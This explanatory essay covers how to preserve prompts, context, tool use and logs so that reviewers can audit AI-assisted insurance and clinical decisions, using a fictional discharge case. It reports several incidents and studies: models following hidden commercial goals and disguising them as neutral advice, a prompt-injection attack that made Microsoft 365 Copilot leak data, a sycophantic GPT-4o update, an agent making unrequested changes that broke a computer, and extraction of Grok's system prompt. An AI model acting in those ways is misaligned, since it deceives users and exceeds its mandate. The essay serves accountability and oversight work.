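# Preserving Task Specifications as Evidence for Reviewing AI-Assisted Decisions

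## What a later reviewer has to find out

Organisations use AI systems to help decide whether a patient gets treatment, whether a customer gets a loan and how a public office answers an application. A regulator, auditor, court, incident investigator or representative of the person affected may later have to judge whether the AI system's recommendation was sound and whether people were right to follow it. To do so, the reviewer needs the task specification as well as the recommendation. The task specification is everything that defined the system's task in that case: its goal, instructions, limits, supplied material, tools and settings.

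Health insurers already use AI for decisions of this kind. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford HAI, cites a 2024 survey in which 56% of large US health insurers reported using AI for utilization management, or deciding which care to pay for. This includes concurrent review, in which an insurer assesses whether a patient already in care still needs it.

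### A discharge on day 14

The following case is fictional. A 79-year-old woman breaks her hip and, after surgery, moves to a rehabilitation facility. Her insurer pays for the stay and reviews it while she is there. On day 12, a nurse at the insurer opens her file and asks an AI assistant whether to extend the stay. The assistant recommends discharge on day 14, on the grounds that she walks forty metres with a frame, her wound has healed, and therapy can continue at home. The nurse agrees, the insurer stops paying, and the woman goes home. Eight months later, her family appeals.

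Two very different instructions could have produced exactly that recommendation. The insurer's software may have prompted the assistant with "Is further care medically needed?" or with "Find grounds for discharge by day 14."

If the software asked the neutral question, the recommendation is an opinion about the patient. It may be wrong, and the reviewer can check it against the therapy notes. If the software told the assistant to find grounds for discharge, the recommendation is a list of arguments for one side, and the date came from the insurer rather than from her condition. The reviewer can then conclude little from the omission of her dizziness on the stairs, because nobody asked the assistant for reasons to keep her.

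Suppose, with made-up numbers, that when asked the neutral question the assistant recommends discharge for 90% of patients who are ready to go home and 20% of those who are not. A recommendation to discharge is then 4.5 times as likely for a ready patient as for an unready one, and it would move a reviewer from 50% to about 82% confidence that the patient is ready. If told to find grounds for discharge, the assistant might recommend it for 95% of the ready and 85% of the unready. The same recommendation would then be almost no evidence about the patient, because it is only about 1.1 times as likely for a ready patient and would move the reviewer from 50% to 53%.

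Most current models change their recommendations to follow an instruction like this. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models everyday decisions with two options each, in fields including health and insurance. They recorded which option each model preferred without a goal, then added one sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions an organisation gives a model before any user writes to it) to make the other option the goal. In one example, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's tight finances as the reason.

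Fourteen of the 15 models followed the goal, though to very different degrees. Across the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the company's option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. For Google's Gemini models it reached 86.5% to 91.4%, while for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol it stayed at 2.1% or less. So a reviewer who has the instruction also needs to know exactly which model version produced the answer to judge how much the instruction is likely to have mattered. These rates come from invented single exchanges in which the goal always conflicted with the model's own advice. When an insurer's goal and the patient's condition support the same decision, the instruction may change nothing.

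A reviewer can sometimes work out the goal from the conversation. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell replies written under a company goal from similar replies written without one. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a classifier ranks a random goal-driven reply above a random goal-free one, so 50% is no better than guessing. When the system prompt stated the goal openly, the classifiers reached about 95% on open-source models. When it also told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, they fell to 61% on those models and 53% on closed-source models that were not used in training. Two human annotators classified 56% and 66% of a small set of such replies correctly. Training on several styles of instruction raised the 53% to 84%, which is useful for screening many conversations but weak evidence for an accusation in a single case.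 The researchers suggest that platforms make companies register their commercial goals, which would let a reviewer look up the goal instead of inferring it.

### How instructions reach the assistant

A language model takes in text and produces text. The instructions that steer it are called prompts. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, warns that small changes in their wording or tone can markedly change the output. The nurse types one line, the user prompt, into a box, but the model receives much more text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how the code around a model, called its scaffolding, can use a template to combine the system prompt, the user prompt and material from other sources. That other material, such as documents, data and earlier messages, is the context. In the nurse's case, it might be the policy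 terms and whichever therapy notes the software selected.

An innocuous system prompt can shape a decision. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), an experiment on clinical advice, prints one in full. It instructs the model to act as a physician's decision support assistant and make evidence-based recommendations that incorporate any preferences the patient has stated. It also specifies the answer's format: a recommendation of one or two sentences, a list of alternatives, numerical scores for risk and aggressiveness, and two or three sentences of reasoning. If an insurer's version left out the field for alternatives, the nurse would probably not see any and might conclude that none existed.

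The nurse may also have asked a fair question and received an answer to a different one. Developers train models to follow what Ezell and colleagues call an instruction hierarchy, in which a system prompt takes precedence over the user's words. So the nurse can ask "Does she need to stay longer?" while the system prompt tells the model to find grounds for discharge. The nurse's honest recollection of the question would then mislead the reviewer. A copy of today's system prompt might also mislead the reviewer, because the prompt may have changed since the nurse used the model. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

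The nurse's own wording also matters, though its effect is smaller. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same clinical trial abstracts and varied only whether the patient's question leaned positive ("Does X work for Y?") or negative ("Does X not work for Y?"). Pairs of answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time when the framing differed, against 76.2% when the researchers asked the same positive question twice. The four-point gap is statistically significant, but the baseline is arguably more striking, since identical questions about identical evidence led to different conclusions nearly a quarter of the time. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of nine open models on questions from law, medicine and finance, likewise concludes that high accuracy on one phrasing does not guarantee consistent answers across others.

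A professional's typed opinions have more serious effects. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that models given a clinician's faulty reasoning performed worse than they did alone and passed on harmful next steps. In some models, a system prompt that described the user as inexperienced partly reversed this effect. If the nurse wrote "looks ready to go home, do you agree?", the assistant's agreement is weak confirmation.

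Several organisations may have written parts of the input. Suppose an AI company trained the model, a software firm built the assistant on top of it, and the insurer bought the assistant and added its own instructions. Under the EU AI Act, the software firm is the provider, the body that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and the insurer is the deployer, the body that uses the system. An insurer that built its own assistant and put it into service under its own name would be both.

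### Scoring systems, which have no prompt

Insurers also use an older kind of software in such cases, which takes no prompt, so the reviewer has to look elsewhere for the goal. Developers choose a quantity to predict and fit the system to records of past patients. Staff then enter a new patient's details and get a figure. The objective, the quantity or outcome the developers built the system to predict, stays the same for every patient until somebody changes the system.

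nH Predict is a real example, and the subject of a lawsuit. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility and where similar patients went afterwards. (The company does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer more intensive therapy.) The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used the tool in place of physicians to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group denies this. By its account care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it, and only physicians refuse coverage, without relying on the tool. No court has ruled on who is right.

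The dispute over documents shows what people want to know once a decision is challenged. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the insurer to produce documents on how nH Predict works, on its development goals and expected benefits, and on whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The magistrate judge thought the tool's purpose was relevant to a claim that depended on who made the decisions, but its source code, data and rules were not, so the insurer did not have to produce them.

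The order also covered pay, performance reviews and discipline for the staff who make care recommendations, which may matter as much as the software. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a critic's newsletter, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, the target turned the algorithm's prediction into an instruction to staff, and a reviewer who studied only the algorithm would not have found this.

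The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 but did not get an order for these records until March 2026. The companies then asked for 30 more days because the records were complex and spanned nearly a decade, Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. One set of design documents can cover every patient a scoring system has assessed, but the instructions to a language-model assistant can differ from one nurse to the next or change overnight, so somebody has to keep them for each case.

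### The reviewer's questions

The family's appeal comes down to a list of questions that would fit a loan or a benefits decision about as well.

| Question | What it means in the rehabilitation case |
|---|---|
| What question or order did the assistant receive? | "Is further care medically needed?" or "Find grounds for discharge by day 14" |
| Who wrote it? | The software firm, the insurer's managers, the nurse, or each in part |
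| What authority did they have? | Whether a physician approved the day-14 instruction, and whether a nurse may end coverage |
| What goal did the instructions set? | The patient's recovery, a shorter stay, a lower cost |
| What limits did they impose? | For instance, never to recommend discharge without an assessment of the home |
| What information did the assistant have? | Which therapy notes, from which days, and which policy terms |
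| What came back? | The whole answer, with any alternatives and warnings |
| What did the human do with it? | Whether the nurse read the notes and weighed the answer, or accepted it in ten seconds |

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes another list, of ten questions for any decision that settles a disputed status, with or without AI. Each question is tested by checking whether a reader without the answer could still explain the decision, tell how far it reaches, work it out again and challenge it. Several of the questions match the table, but others go beyond it, such as what the decision does not establish and where to contest it. In the rehabilitation case, a finding that the insurer need not pay after day 14 does not establish that the patient had recovered, though a family could easily read it that way.

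*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies similar needs through two hypothetical investigations. In the first, a bank reviews mortgage advice months after its assistant gave it, and needs to know which model version was running, which prompt templates and settings were in use, and who had approved them. In the second, a health system investigates delayed follow-up care after doctors used an assistant to draft their notes. It needs the same information, and also needs to know how often the doctors accepted drafts with few or no edits.

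### Logs, documentation, explanations and decision records

An insurer facing this appeal might well reply that it has records. It probably does, but the word covers several things.

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. For the nurse's query, it might hold a time, a user number, a model version and the length of the answer. It may also hold the text of the query and answer, depending on how somebody set it up. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, and a reviewer could answer a good part of the table from such a log. It could still end when the answer reached the screen, before the nurse did anything. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what, kept so that others can check it. The version Ojewale and colleagues propose covers a system's whole life and includes approvals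 and waivers, so it could show who signed off on the insurer's system prompt. It would not by itself show what the nurse did with this patient's file.

Documentation describes a system in general. Model cards, for example, are short public accounts of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents curated and static, since they usually summarise a system as it stood at one release. A reviewer can learn from them whether the assistant was intended for discharge decisions, but not what happened on day 12.

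An explanation produced afterwards is the most tempting substitute for a record made at the time, but it is unreliable. If somebody asked the assistant eight months later why it recommended discharge, it would answer fluently, but the answer would be new text from a new prompt, perhaps from a newer model, and might have no connection with what happened. A letter drafted by the insurer's lawyers for the appeal has a similar weakness. US courts have long distrusted late reasons from government agencies. As Brandes recounts, they judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not supply new ones. That rule does not bind a private insurer, but the reason for it still applies, because a reader cannot tell an accurate late account from a rationalisation. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer,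 does date from the time of the decision, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the output.

A decision record keeps the task specification, the output and the human's action together for one case. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and result, but less often the step between them. The record need not show that the decision was right, since a full and true record of a bad decision lets a reviewer find the mistake. To establish that a record is true, the reviewer needs something outside it, such as the items it cites or a second record held by someone else.

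In the rehabilitation case, such a record may exist only in pieces. The AI company may have stored the text of the exchange. The software firm may have the system prompt as it stood on day 12. The insurer has the nurse's note and perhaps an email about day 14, and the family has a letter saying that coverage ended.

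## The parts of a task specification and what each one shows

Each part of the task specification reveals mistakes that the other parts don't, so a reviewer who has only some of them can easily blame the wrong thing. Suppose the insurer hands over only the nurse's question and the assistant's answer. The reviewer might fault the nurse for asking badly when the problem was in the system prompt, or fault the assistant for ignoring the patient's dizziness when the software never supplied the note that mentioned it.

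### The objective

A system can meet a sensible-looking objective and still harm patients. In one well-known example, US hospitals and insurers used a commercial risk score to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the score understated how ill Black patients were.

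The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, using scores and health records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

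The fault lay in the algorithm's target. The stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they got less care. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted their costs accurately.

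An auditor who tested the score against its own target would have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had the objective as well as the inputs and outputs, access that outside researchers rarely get. They checked their explanation by training three new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

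Human review helped little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random and 26.9% if the sickest patients in each score band had been picked. If doctors who had the patients' records corrected so little, an insurer should not expect a nurse to make up for a badly chosen objective.

Cost was a plausible choice because the programmes aim partly to save money and the rest of the industry predicted it too. A reviewer therefore needs more than a statement of purpose. "Identify patients with complex needs" would have described this score honestly while concealing the error. The record has to put the purpose next to the exact quantity the developers trained the system to predict. Providers of high-risk systems will have to document that quantity once the EU AI Act's rules for those systems apply.

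A tool that predicts length of stay could have the same flaw. If its developers trained it on the number of days insurers had paid for, past refusals to pay would shorten its forecasts, and a nurse would see only the predicted number of days.

### The system prompt

Developers need months to build a new scoring system, but anyone with access can change a language model's standing instructions in minutes. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 directed Grok's reply bot on X to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some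 sources in February.

A reviewer who had only the conversations might have concluded that the model had learned a conspiracy theory in training. With the prompt and its editing history, xAI could trace the replies to one edit made at a specific time. A faulty prompt edit is a different problem from faulty training, and a different person is responsible for it.

Outsiders could not easily tell which answers the edit to Grok's prompt had affected. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edit was responsible, while *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reported that the company did blame the edit. A stored copy of the prompt used for that answer would show whether the edit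 was still in place.

xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on, and xAI has a public repository for them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The next incident tested how much that helped. On 8 July 2025 xAI noticed that Grok was producing offensive replies, which included antisemitic tropes and Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, read the published prompts and guessed that two lines in them were to blame, one of which encouraged well-substantiated claims even if they were politically incorrect. Two days later the company posted its own findings. It had experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three other lines, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". As Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), that line appears nowhere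 in the history of the published prompts. xAI had been updating the repository by hand.

So if xAI's account is right, a knowledgeable reader of the official prompts blamed the wrong lines, because the prompts in use were different. Publishing prompts still commits a company to a text, lets outsiders compare versions and makes it riskier to write a disreputable standing instruction. But a published prompt is little proof of what happened in any one answer. A reviewer would also need evidence that the published version was in use for that product when the answer was generated, that the software added no further instructions, and that the instructions affected the answer. It can also be hard to tell which file to read, since xAI changed two separate prompt files when it fixed two more problems that month.

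Asking an assistant for its own prompt is no substitute for preserving it. One user got Grok 4 Heavy to produce what looked like its system prompt, but Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search.

Insurers have no similar habit of publishing prompts, so the family's reviewer would probably have to ask for the prompt. The reviewer would need the version in use when the nurse sent the question on day 12 and the name of whoever approved it.

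### The user prompt

The nurse's exact words show what the nurse wanted to know and how clearly the nurse asked. Ezell and colleagues list unclear requests among the causes of AI incidents. They give a harmless example, in which a user asks for a concise summary without specifying a length, such as three sentences. The ambiguity in "Is she ready to go home?" could hurt someone, because the question might mean ready to go home with a therapist visiting every day or ready to manage the stairs alone. If the nurse meant one and the assistant answered the other, a reviewer without the wording would see a clinical error and miss the misunderstanding.

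The nurse may also have typed facts that are not in the patient's file, such as "her daughter lives with her". If that was wrong, a reviewer could not find the mistake by checking the therapy notes.

Reviewers should be more careful about blaming an answer on the question's slant. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, repeating the same question produced about 85% as much disagreement as reversing its slant. So a family that rephrases the nurse's question and gets a different answer has proved very little. To show that the slant mattered, they would have to ask both versions many times and compare the results.

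A clinician's mistaken opinion in the prompt can do more harm, and a summary of the question may leave it out. A case note could record both "Looks ready to go home, do you agree?" and "Does she need to stay longer?" as "asked AI about discharge".

### Context

The assistant's answer did not mention that the patient was dizzy on the stairs. Only a copy of what the assistant received can show whether it overlooked the note about this or never received it. The insurer would need to fix the model or its instructions if the assistant overlooked the note, or the software that selects the notes if the assistant never received it.

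Context can also be missing only some of the time. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. Sometimes the order database rejects the request because the agent has made too many, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Similarly, an insurer's assistant that failed to open the latest therapy note might reason from one that was four days old. Someone who tested the system the next morning would find it working normally.

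Context can also contain instructions. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data by sending its user an email with hidden commands, a technique called prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories omit the emails, intermediate prompts, outputs and other records an investigator would need to explain why Copilot complied. Harmless-looking instructions can also become harmful in the wrong context. One of the lines xAI blamed in July 2025 told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which is harmful when the post is hateful.

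Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what organisations should record when an attacker compromises an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. They recommend keeping the full context, because manipulated text may be gone by the time anyone investigates. For outside data, they accept a version number if the source has one and the agent can't write to the source. Otherwise, they recommend keeping a full copy. They also recommend recording everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory. If the insurer's assistant carries notes from one case to the next, a note about another patient could have influenced the answer on day 12, and neither the nurse nor the patient's file would reveal this.

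### Tools and permissions

Tools are the programs an assistant can operate, such as a search of a patient's file or an outgoing mail system, and permissions set what it may do with them. An assistant may have access to many tools and use only one, so Pustozerova and colleagues ask for a record of both possible and actual tool use.

Grok again shows why actual use matters. In July 2025, users saw from the new Grok 4's visible searches that, when asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes looked on X for posts by Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before answering. xAI explained, in a statement Willison quotes, that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. A reviewer who had the original prompt and the answer, but not the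 searches, would have had little chance of working out where the opinion came from.

Permissions show how much damage an assistant could have done, and on whose authority. Ezell and colleagues describe a programmer's agent that had remote access to a computer, made changes nobody had asked for, and left the machine unusable. In the rehabilitation case, the reviewer would want to know whether the assistant could only advise or could also send the letter ending coverage.

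It also matters whose identity the assistant used. Pustozerova and colleagues want the record to show, for each tool call, whether an agent used a particular user's access or its own identity. If the insurer's assistant opened therapy notes through the nurse's login and the nurse never read them, the access log would correctly show which login was used but wrongly suggest that the nurse had reviewed the notes.

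In an earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested putting much of this information in an "agent card" to accompany an agent's actions. The card could list the agent's goals, permissions and tools, whether a person or another agent had started it, and the people and companies behind it. They also proposed logs of the agent's activity, ranging from brief summaries to a record of everything it did. They thought the level of detail should depend on the risk, since detailed logs of people's agents are close to being detailed logs of the people.

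### The model version and settings

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it too eager to flatter users and agree with them. Ezell and colleagues recount that even OpenAI was unsure of the cause, but suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to produce the problem. A nurse who asked the model the same leading question just before and just after the update could have received different answers, even though every prompt on file stayed the same. A reviewer who knew only the name "GPT-4o" would look for the cause in the prompts instead of the update.

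A failure can also result from the model and the prompt together. After the MechaHitler incident, the programmer Ian Bicking objected that it was credulous to blame a change of prompt, because small changes did not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. Willison called the point astute. If Bicking was right, xAI's three lines explain when Grok misbehaved but not why so small a change was enough to cause it.

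The settings include temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the seed, a number the software uses to generate that randomness. Ezell and colleagues want both in an incident report, mainly so that investigators can try to reproduce the output. Other settings can explain an answer directly. If the insurer's software capped the length of replies, it might have cut off a closing paragraph of warnings. The nurse would have seen a confident recommendation, and the reviewer might conclude that the model had produced no warnings.

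### The person and the assignment

The last part of the specification records who asked, in what role and under what targets. Without it, a reviewer will tend to treat the nurse's agreement as a second, independent opinion, which it may not be. Potter reported that staff at UnitedHealth Group were under pressure to keep patients' stays close to an algorithm's projections. A nurse under that kind of pressure has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the patient.

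The nurse may not have started the review either. A scheduling program could have opened it automatically on day 12, or a manager could have asked for reviews of all stays longer than ten days. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want the record to identify the person or agent that originally started a task.

They also distinguish the autonomy that designers intend from the autonomy a system has in practice. An insurer may design its assistant to advise a nurse, who makes the decision. If the nurses accept nearly every recommendation within seconds, the assistant is in effect making the decisions. A reviewer needs both the nurse's actions in the case under review and the acceptance rate across many cases, because neither the design documents nor a single case can show this.

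Recording those actions is harder than it sounds. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a log entry for a click on a region of a web page, which is useful only when somebody can translate it into "clicked the approve button". They also caution that people involved in an incident may disagree about what happened, which is a good reason to have the nurse write a sentence of explanation at the time. More intrusive records, such as how long the nurse looked at each note, would help the family's reviewer, but the insurer could also use them to police its staff. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using the existence of logs as an excuse to surveil workers.

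### Two proposals for what to keep

Ezell and colleagues work back from an incident to its causes, an approach borrowed from aviation investigators, who trace an accident from a pilot's error to the organisation's habits. They sort the causes into three groups. System factors, such as training and the system prompt, stay the same across uses. Contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a misleading document, are specific to the particular use. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. They use this label for observable behaviour, without assuming a humanlike mind.

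They then match each record to the causes it can expose. A system prompt helps an investigator find system factors, while user prompts, outside information and tool details help them find contextual ones. Outputs and reasoning traces can help with all three kinds of cause.

Because much of this information is sensitive, they divide it in two. An incident report should contain the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and, if necessary, redacted logs. Developers and deployers should keep the rest and give it to investigators on request, including the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the components around it, a change history, and any tool errors. For serious incidents, investigators might also need access to the scaffolding code or the model itself.

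Ojewale and colleagues start from the system and ask what changed, when and who allowed it. Their audit trail has separate entries for human decisions, namely approvals, waivers that permit an exception to a normal control, and attestations (formal statements on matters such as licensing). Each entry names the responsible person and gives the reason, the scope and any conditions. They also built a small open-source program to show that a company could add one of these trails to existing software with modest effort.

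The two proposals differ most on how much text to keep. Ezell and colleagues would keep all of it, while Ojewale and colleagues want logs to contain as little personal material as possible and to favour metadata, such as times and version numbers, over raw text. For each exchange, their program records a hash, which is a short code computed from the text, and optionally a brief preview. A reviewer can use the hash to check whether someone else's copy matches the original, but can't recover the text from it if nobody kept a copy. Ojewale and colleagues also allow the trail to point to fuller logs under tighter access controls, so a company could follow both proposals.

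Either proposal alone would leave a serious gap in the evidence for the family's appeal. The audit trail could show which version of the system prompt was running on day 12 and who had approved it, but it would lack the nurse's question and the therapy notes if the insurer kept only metadata for each exchange. The records that Ezell and colleagues list would include those texts, but not who approved the instruction or what the nurse did with the answer. Even a perfect trail would not establish why the assistant recommended discharge, since Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that it shows the order of events and not their causes.

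Privacy is a serious objection to keeping full text, especially for medical notes. But when somebody may appeal the decision, it is a stronger argument for limiting who can read the text than for never storing it. Hospitals keep the full content of patients' charts despite its sensitivity, rather than recording only the time of each entry.

### A decision record for the rehabilitation case

The example record below combines the two proposals and adds the assignment and the nurse's response. The entries are invented, and the wording of the disputed instruction is still unsettled.

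| Field | What the insurer would keep | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The assistant's stated purpose; for any score it used, the exact quantity predicted and the data behind it, such as days of care that insurers paid for | What goal did the instructions set? |
| System prompt | The full text in force on day 12, with its version number, including "Is further care medically needed?" or "Find grounds for discharge by day 14" | What question or order did the assistant receive? What goal did the instructions set? |
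| Authorship and approval | Who wrote each part of the prompt, who approved it, when and for what reason | Who wrote it? What authority did they have? |
| Limits | "Never recommend discharge without an assessment of the home", with any waiver and the name of whoever granted it | What limits did the instructions impose? |
| User prompt | The nurse's exact words, including any facts or opinions the nurse added | What question or order did the assistant receive? Who wrote it? |
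| Context | The policy terms and therapy notes as supplied, anything the assistant read from memory, and a list of notes on file that it did not receive | What information did the assistant have? |
| Tools and permissions | What the assistant could open, change or send; what it did; which searches failed; whose login it used | What information did the assistant have? What limits did the instructions impose? |
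| Model version and settings | The exact release, temperature, seed and limit on length, and the version of the surrounding software | What came back, and from which system? |
| Output | The whole answer as the model produced it and as the nurse's screen displayed it | What came back? |
| Human assignment | Who or what opened the review; the nurse's role and power to end coverage; any target for length of stay | What authority did they have? What goal did the instructions set? |
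| Human action | Which notes the nurse opened, what the nurse changed, a reason in the nurse's own words, and any physician's signature | What did the human do with it? |
| Decision and notice | The date coverage ended, the letter to the family and how to appeal | What did the human do with it? |

The insurer would not have to copy all of this for every patient. The objective, system prompt, approvals and permissions may stay the same for thousands of cases, so it can store each version once and put the version number in each case record, provided it never overwrites an old version. The nurse's words, the notes, the answer and the nurse's response need a new entry for each case.

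It should also fill in every field, even when there is nothing to report. An empty "Limits" field could mean that nobody set any limits or that nobody wrote them down. "None set", with a name and a date, gives the family something they can challenge.

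## How the record is captured and where it is lost

No single organisation is likely to hold every field of that record. The nurse's question passes from the insurer to the software firm, then to the company that runs the model, and the answer comes back the same way. Each party sees part of the task specification and decides for itself what to store.

### Who can see what

| Party | What it can see and store | What it usually can't see |
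|---|---|---|
| Nurse (user) | The question as typed, the answer on the screen, the notes the nurse opened | The system prompt; which notes the software sent to the model |
| Insurer (deployer) | Its own added instructions and who approved them, staff targets, the patient's file, the final decision | The software firm's instructions and the full text sent to the model, unless the firm shares them |
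| Software firm (application vendor) | The full text sent to the model, where each piece came from, tool use, settings, the answer | Staff targets, notes the nurse read elsewhere, often the final decision |
| Model company | The full text as it arrived, the answer, the exact model version | Who wrote or approved each line; what happened to the patient |

The software firm can see the most, because its program assembles the text. The model company receives the same text but may be unable to tell whether "Find grounds for discharge by day 14" came from the insurer or from the software firm. The insurer has to answer the family's appeal, yet it may never have seen the text that produced the recommendation. Unless its contract requires the software firm to return a full copy with each answer, the insurer will have to ask for one eight months later, when the text may no longer exist.

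### What logging software leaves out

The software firm may not have the text either. Developers often use standard logging tools, many of which follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of a program's activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers requests to AI models. A span is the record of one operation, such as a single request.

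By default, the span for the nurse's question would include the model the software requested, the model that answered, settings such as temperature, and the number of input and output tokens (word fragments). It would not include the system prompt, the nurse's words, the therapy notes or the answer. OpenTelemetry tells developers of logging tools to capture these only if users opt in. The details an assistant passes to its tools, the results it gets back and the list of documents it retrieves are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes the system instructions opt-in too. A firm that accepts the defaults therefore keeps a good record of the model and its settings, but almost no record of the task it was given.

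OpenTelemetry has sensible reasons for this. Prompts and answers are bulky and often sensitive, and an engineer investigating a slow service should not be reading a patient's therapy notes. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately under its own access controls and putting a reference in the log. This would suit an insurer well, but someone has to set it up.

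A reviewer can still learn some things from the default log. It should include the reason the model stopped writing, so a reviewer could discover that a length limit cut off the assistant's closing warnings, even without having the answer. A sudden jump in the number of input tokens might also be a sign that somebody had lengthened the system prompt, though it wouldn't show what they had added.

Opting in does not guarantee a full record. Logging tools may shorten or filter messages, and many services keep only a sample of their spans. A sample is enough to monitor performance, but it doesn't help a family whose case fell outside it. The recorded provider name can also be wrong, because several services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

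The conventions are still in development. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, according to a notice on its *Generative AI semantic conventions* page. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, says content capture is still opt-in in the current version.

### Other ways to lose the text

Companies that run models commonly delete business customers' prompts and answers after a set period, often a few weeks. Under zero data retention, they don't store this text at all, with exceptions such as text the law requires them to keep. A health insurer has good reason to want this, since any extra copy of a medical file could leak. The insurer or the software firm can still keep its own copy. But if the model company stores nothing and the software firm uses the default logging settings, the nurse's question may be gone as soon as the window closes, even though each company made a defensible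 choice.

Records are harder to capture when staff use private accounts. If the nurse finds the official assistant slow and asks a chatbot on a personal account instead, the insurer has no log and may not know that AI was used. The only copy may be in the nurse's chat history, which the nurse can delete. An insurer can reduce this risk by providing a tool that staff want to use and having them state in the case note whether they used any other.

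Pasting separates text from its source. A nurse who pastes two paragraphs from a therapy note gives the model the words without their date or author, and may leave out a third paragraph about dizziness. A full log would preserve what the nurse pasted, but a reviewer would have to compare it with the patient's file to find what was missing. The model's answer can also lose its source, because once the nurse pastes it into the case notes, it looks like the nurse's own writing.

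The software firm may also treat its prompts as trade secrets and refuse to show them to the insurer, which then has to answer for instructions it has never read. This is less serious than deletion, because a court or regulator can order a firm to disclose a text it still has. The insurer can at least get the firm to promise to keep every version.

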